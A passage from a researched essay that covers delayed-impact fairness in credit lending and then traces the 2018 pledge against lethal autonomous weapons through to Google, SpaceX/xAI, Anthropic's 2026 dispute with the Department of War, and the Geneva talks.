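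They also suggest dropping the criteria and having the bank directly maximise the rise in A's mean score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. It would lend down to the peak of the outcome curve, or as far as the limit allows. In the example with A at 10 per cent, this means lending to half of A, which costs the bank 1.5 units per 100 applicants and raises A's mean by 12.75. Demographic parity costs the bank 7.5 units and lowers A's mean.

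The alternative does not involve group B, so it leaves the gap in lending rates largely in place. It also works only if the bank can predict how a loan will affect the borrower.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model covers a single round, although its subject is long-term impact. Liu and colleagues defend this choice in the abridged version of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, published by IJCAI in 2019. They argue that designers usually know when they will next evaluate a system and perhaps redesign it, and that over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than the bank's policy. The step can also be repeated mathematically. Their defense is reasonable for a bank that reviews its rules regularly, but it leaves open whether the harm from the first round grows or fades in later ones.

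The assumption that refusal has no effect matters more. Liu and colleagues concede that a refused application can lower a credit score, but say the effect is small compared with that of a default. They add that wrongful refusals still show up in the model as a growing gap between the groups. Their results also hold in a version where refusal has its own effect, as long as maximizing profit still does not lower the group's mean score.

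That condition is easy to break in the example. If A is 10 per cent of the population and each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points, a lender maximising profit refuses 80 per cent of A, and the group's mean score falls by 29.5 points. Under demographic parity it falls by 15.25. Parity becomes the better policy for A once a refusal lowers the score by more than about 26 points. A refusal is unlikely to lower a credit score that much. But Liu and colleagues say that many of their results also apply to well-being in general, and losing the chance to buy a home or keep a business open could easily do that much harm to a person's well-being.

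The third assumption is that someone knows how a loan changes the borrower's score. Liu and colleagues reply that other work on causes and discrimination makes a stronger assumption, that someone knows how race or gender affects the other variables in the data. A bank is more likely to be able to find out what happens after it lends.

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replaced this assumption with a weaker one. Their algorithm, ELF, needs only records of what happened to people after earlier decisions, such as their savings rate two years later, instead of a formula for the effect of a decision. It reweights the records to estimate the effect of a new policy. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 20 per cent of the time and the new one would do so 40 per cent of the time, each recorded approval of such an applicant counts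 double.

The user defines what counts as unfair and sets the acceptable risk of getting an unfair model, for example 5 per cent. ELF keeps the risk below that limit, and returns no model if the data cannot support one. This guarantee holds only if conditions have not changed since the bank collected its records, which is a strong assumption when outcomes take years to appear. The bank's old policy must also have had some chance of making each relevant decision, because a bank that has never lent to people with low scores has no record of how such loans would turn out.

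### Users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), a runner-up for the ICML award, examines a different kind of feedback. Developers usually train systems such as speech recognisers to minimise the average error. A minority contributes little to the average, so the system serves it badly, some of its members leave, and the next version has even less of their data to learn from. In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and nearly equal accuracy, but after 500 rounds of retraining one group had almost disappeared. The remedy was to ignore small errors during training and give large ones extra weight, which protects any sufficiently large group even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to it. The researchers tested this on an autocomplete system with tweets in African-American and Standard American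 English. Among people typing the African-American tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction fell slightly for the other tweets. The researchers then used these answers to simulate the long-run effects. They call the method unsuitable for loans, because the people with the largest errors may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

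### When a fairer policy benefits both sides

The study of long-term fairness has since become a field of its own. In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) proposed its first taxonomy and concluded that checking fairness once does not capture unfairness over longer periods. Several groups have designed algorithms that learn policies for many rounds of decisions. These algorithms usually require either knowing how decisions change people or experimenting on them, and a court can hardly randomize bail decisions to learn their effects.

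Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reversed the 2018 question by asking when a fairer policy that looks more expensive on existing data becomes better for the lender after the population changes, without being worse for applicants. In their model, the lender gives fairness a weight between 0 and 1 and chooses the best policy for that weight. They then apply each policy again to the population that resulted from its first use.

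An applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point shows why this can happen. In the example above, that person has p = 0.8 and an expected profit of zero. If repayment raises p to 0.85, the next loan has an expected profit of 5 × 0.85 − 4 = 0.25 units. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses next time and loses nothing more. Accepting this person therefore loses nothing on average now and brings an expected 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 units later. For people slightly below the break-even point, whom a lender with no concern for fairness refuses, the later gain still outweighs the small expected loss on the first loan.

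Valdrighi and colleagues proved that in such cases, for every fairness weight below a certain level, some higher weight does at least as well for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them. The main condition is that a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point costs the lender less, on average, after being accepted than after being refused.

The result also depends on which idea of fairness the lender follows. The proof is simplest for one that comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*). A lender following this principle tries to reduce refusals in the worse-off group and never has to lend less to the other group. An egalitarian lender tries to close the gap between the groups, which it can also do by refusing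 more people in the better-off group. This loses good customers, so the gain from the disadvantaged group must exceed that loss.

The difference was clear in simulations with credit scores from the same Federal Reserve source that Liu and colleagues used. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points and kept the other two effects at +75 and −150. A moderate fairness weight reduced the lender's later losses under the Rawlsian version. Under the egalitarian version, the lender did best with no fairness weight, because most applicants were white and the policy raised their threshold.

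The case for fairness grew stronger as repayment raised scores by more. With a gain of 37.5 points, every weight below about 0.09 was a mistake, and with a gain of 150 points, every weight below about 0.27 was. At these weights, the score threshold for black applicants fell from about 655 to 620 in the first case and 550 in the second, while the threshold for white applicants did not change.

These findings are compatible with those of 2018. Liu and colleagues found harm when a strict rule forced the bank to lend to people who would probably default, whereas Valdrighi and colleagues found gains from lending a little below the break-even point, where most borrowers still repay. If that point is above 2/3, as in the example, lowering the threshold slightly also raises the new borrowers' expected scores. The comparison favours the fairer policy in one way, because it counts the lender's losses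 in the second round but not those from the extra loans in the first. Those first-round losses are tiny near the break-even point but grow as the threshold falls.

A lender can also gain when its borrowers are harmed. In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repayment brought borrowers no benefit, while default still cost them 150 points. They measured the lender's performance by accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counted as an error. As the fairness weight rose, more black applicants got loans, defaulted and lost points. Their chances of repaying fell, so the model could then refuse them correctly, and its accuracy improved. The improvement disappeared when the researchers counted only profits and losses on actual loans.

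## The pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

On 18 July 2018, three days after ICML closed, Max Tegmark announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in an invited talk at IJCAI. The signers promised to have no involvement with such weapons. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pledge. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, was another key organiser.

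### What the signers promised

In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. They argued on moral grounds that if a machine decides to kill, the blame may fall on the wrong person or on nobody. They also raised the practical concern that such weapons would make killing easier, less risky for the attacker and harder to trace, and that a single group could start an arms race that no existing institution was able to manage.

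In the institute's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Conn (2018) used the term lethal autonomous weapons only where no human makes the final decision to kill. This excluded the drones of the time, because people controlled them, and systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human. Neither exclusion is in the pledge itself, which describes the weapons only as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention".

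More than 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed the pledge when it launched. Kumar (2018), in *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*, reported more than 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals by 4 August. The total was 5,218 in August 2026, so more than half of the signers joined in the first few weeks. Signing took little more than filling in a web form. The list of organisations includes two companies twice and one entry that reads only "founder".

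The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind and University College London among the organisations that signed the pledge. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, also signed personally, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Google itself did not sign, although Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, and many of its engineers did. Elon Musk signed as an individual, but neither SpaceX nor Tesla is on the list, nor is OpenAI, which he had co-founded.

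### Earlier letters and the spring of 2018

The institute had already presented an open letter at IJCAI 2015 in Buenos Aires, in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In August 2017, 116 roboticists and AI researchers wrote to the United Nations (Morris, 2017). An accompanying press release called for a ban, but the letter's wording was more cautious.

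Both letters called on governments to act without committing their signers to anything. The pledge repeated that call but also committed its signers. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a summary from a US defence information centre, described it as the first time that those involved had individually promised not to develop the technology.

Two disputes that spring had suggested that such promises could work. Google employees protested when they learned that the company was supplying AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Dozens of experts also announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean research university that was reportedly working with a defence firm on software for "AI-based" missiles. Meyer (2018) reports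 in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* that the university denied working on killer robots and promised not to research "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

Governments were moving more slowly. They were discussing the weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and had made the talks formal at the end of 2016. By April 2018, 26 countries supported some kind of ban, including China, though it wanted to prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development. The signers hoped to influence the next meeting, due in August.

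### How a promise might change anything

The signers wrote that "stigmatizing and preventing such an arms race" should be a high priority. UNA-UK, a signatory and British association that supports the United Nations, expected the stigma to come from combined pressure by civil society, academics and companies. Tegmark's model was the stigma against biological weapons, which a treaty forbids and most biologists want nothing to do with.

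A pledge might also make it harder for developers of autonomous weapons to recruit. Building such a weapon requires people who can write vision and navigation software, and in 2018 these people were scarce and could choose their employers. This is roughly what happened at Google, which needed the employees who objected. KAIST likewise depended on the goodwill of foreign colleagues.

In both disputes, however, the protesters were withholding something from a particular organisation and could see whether it gave in. The pledge had no such target. Many signers, including peace groups, a medical association and a maker of robot hands, were also promising not to do work that they would never have done. A firm like Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, gave up more because it had the skills to build autonomous weapons.

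The pledge provides for no monitoring, reports or penalties, and it does not define "support". For example, a company might sell an image-recognition model to an air force, whose analysts use it to sort photographs. That use involves no lethal autonomous weapon, but if the air force later connects the model to a drone that fires without human approval, the company has supplied an essential part, perhaps without knowing it. The same problem arises with satellite links, cloud computing and language models. A strict reading of "support" would rule out most sales to armed forces, and a loose one would permit almost anything short of assembling the weapon.

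### The critics and the military case

Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former Pentagon adviser, was an early critic of the pledge. In a report by The Verge that MacSurfer (2018) carried, he said it was unlikely to affect international policy. He thought the effort lacked "sustained engagement" by AI researchers to explain their worries to policymakers. Most governments already accepted the main promise, and at least 30 countries had supervised autonomous weapons that shot down rockets and missiles. The real debate was about the cases in between, and the press release was vague about them.

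The definition in the press release probably covers a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any that it finds. The software selects a vehicle rather than a person, but the crew dies. The definition probably doesn't cover a gun turret that chooses its human targets and leaves a soldier to press a button each time. If the soldier approves every suggestion within a second, a person still makes the final decision, but only formally. The human has little real control in either case.

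The first military argument for autonomy is speed. A person cannot approve each shot when dozens of rockets arrive at once, which is why the defensive systems exist. Autonomy also lets a drone finish an attack after the enemy jams the radio link that a remote pilot would need, and it lets a few operators use hundreds of drones, which they could not steer by hand. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because machines feel neither fear nor anger.

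*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a speech in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that could adapt quickly, with engineers and soldiers working together, more than the need for any one type of drone.

The organisers had answers to some of this. Walsh replied that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and dies. This is an objection in principle, which better software would not necessarily meet. Conn raised the risk that criminals could hack the weapons or buy them on the black market. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a member of the institute, appealed to the self-interest of the great powers. In Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he called weapons that need few people and leave few traces the "perfect tool" for terrorists and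 rogue states. Existing military powers might hand their advantage to fringe groups by developing them.

Tallinn's argument is a good reason for a treaty, because even strong countries could be harmed by the spread of these weapons, but it is a weaker reason for a voluntary pledge. If the weapons are cheap and easy to copy, a terrorist group can build them without help from anyone who signed. The comparison with biological weapons also has a weakness. Armies found germs hard to aim and dangerous to their own side, so they lost relatively little by giving them up, while drones have become central to the fighting in Ukraine.

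### Google and DeepMind

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the commitment it had made after the Maven protests. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, announced the change and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. Five months later the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

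Google did not break the Stockholm pledge when it deleted its rule against weapons. It had never signed the pledge, and national security work need not involve weapons. DeepMind and Hassabis did sign, and both remain bound by it. Deleting the rule is not the same as developing a weapon, but it was odd for a signer to announce the deletion.

It has also become harder to separate DeepMind from its parent. DeepMind signed the pledge in 2018 under its own name, as a research laboratory. In 2023 Google merged it with the company's other main AI group, and the combined unit develops the Gemini models that Google sells. If a customer built Gemini into a weapon that chose its own human targets, Google would have sold the model, but a signatory would have developed it. The pledge leaves open whether that would count as support.

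### Musk and the drone swarm contest

In February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported, citing unnamed sources, that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered a secretive contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the Pentagon launched the $100 million contest in January and planned to run it for six months in five phases. Entrants begin with software that turns spoken orders into instructions for many drones at once. Later phases include finding targets and, finally, attacking them.

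Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, compared the entry with Musk's signing of the pledge in 2018. Neither SpaceX nor xAI had signed it, and xAI did not exist until 2023. But Musk runs both companies, and a chief executive can hardly keep a promise not to participate in making a weapon while directing a company to make it. His signature therefore matters more than that of a Google engineer who has no say over Google's contracts.

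Entering the contest did not in itself break the promise. Whether the swarm would break it depends on what the operator's voice controls. If the operator picks out a vehicle and orders the swarm to hit it, a person has made the decision to kill. If the order is to destroy anything hostile in a valley, the software determines who is hostile, and the swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon by the institute's definition. The contest's published aims allow either. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate the commands, not control the drones.

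OpenAI had a smaller role in the contest through a partner, Applied Intuition. It limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and excluded flying the drones, selecting targets and integrating weapons. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project. In September Hegseth also named Musk a co-director of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare and the technology the United States will need for it.

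### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The most serious conflict over these weapons involved Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and had never signed the pledge. The company supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, under contracts that had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to use only models without company restrictions on lawful military applications, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic until the end of the week to drop its safeguards, according to Reason (2026).

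Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He also called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He had offered to help make fully autonomous weapons more reliable.

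Amodei's position is much narrower than the pledge, whose signers agreed that the decision to kill should *never* be delegated to a machine. His objection would disappear once the technology and its oversight were good enough. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had submitted a proposal to the drone swarm contest during the negotiations.

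The forum post *Department of War* reproduces Hegseth's reply that the department must have "full, unrestricted access" to the models for every lawful purpose. No US law banned fully autonomous weapons, so lawful purposes could include them. On 4 March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) responded that the company would challenge the decision in court, and that the designation affected only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

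Anthropic's restriction had a force that the pledge lacked, because it applied to a product that a specific customer wanted. Anthropic also risked its government business by imposing the restriction, whereas an academic could sign the pledge in 2018 without losing anything.

Tegmark commended the company but expected less of private promises as a stopgap until laws were passed than at the pledge's launch in Stockholm in 2018. Tegmark had then praised AI leaders for "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect", though the signers were already asking for laws as well. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (Tegmark, 2026), Tegmark wrote that people's safety and rights should not depend on rules a company sets for itself, and that lawmakers should prohibit fully autonomous weapons in the United States and worldwide.

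### Governments in late 2026

The talks the signers had hoped to influence were still going on eight years later. On 21 November 2026, after a week of negotiations in Geneva, the parties to the weapons convention agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft them. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the rules may be legally binding or optional.

About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russia's opposition weakened the final agreement. Support for binding rules has grown since 2018, when 26 countries backed a ban, though a ban and binding rules are not the same demand. The pledge may have contributed, but so did years of campaigning and the war in Ukraine, and nobody can say how much each mattered.

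The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty. Tegmark complained that governments had settled for a fourteenth year of talks "while these weapons enable atrocities". Activists said armed drones that can attack on their own had already appeared in some conflict zones, though not yet in large numbers.

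Nine days after the Geneva decision, Pentagon officials set a timetable for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, a year before the Geneva experts' two years are up. Its mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Many of these may remain under human control, so the command is not in itself a decision to let machines choose whom to kill. It needs legislation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress passes none.
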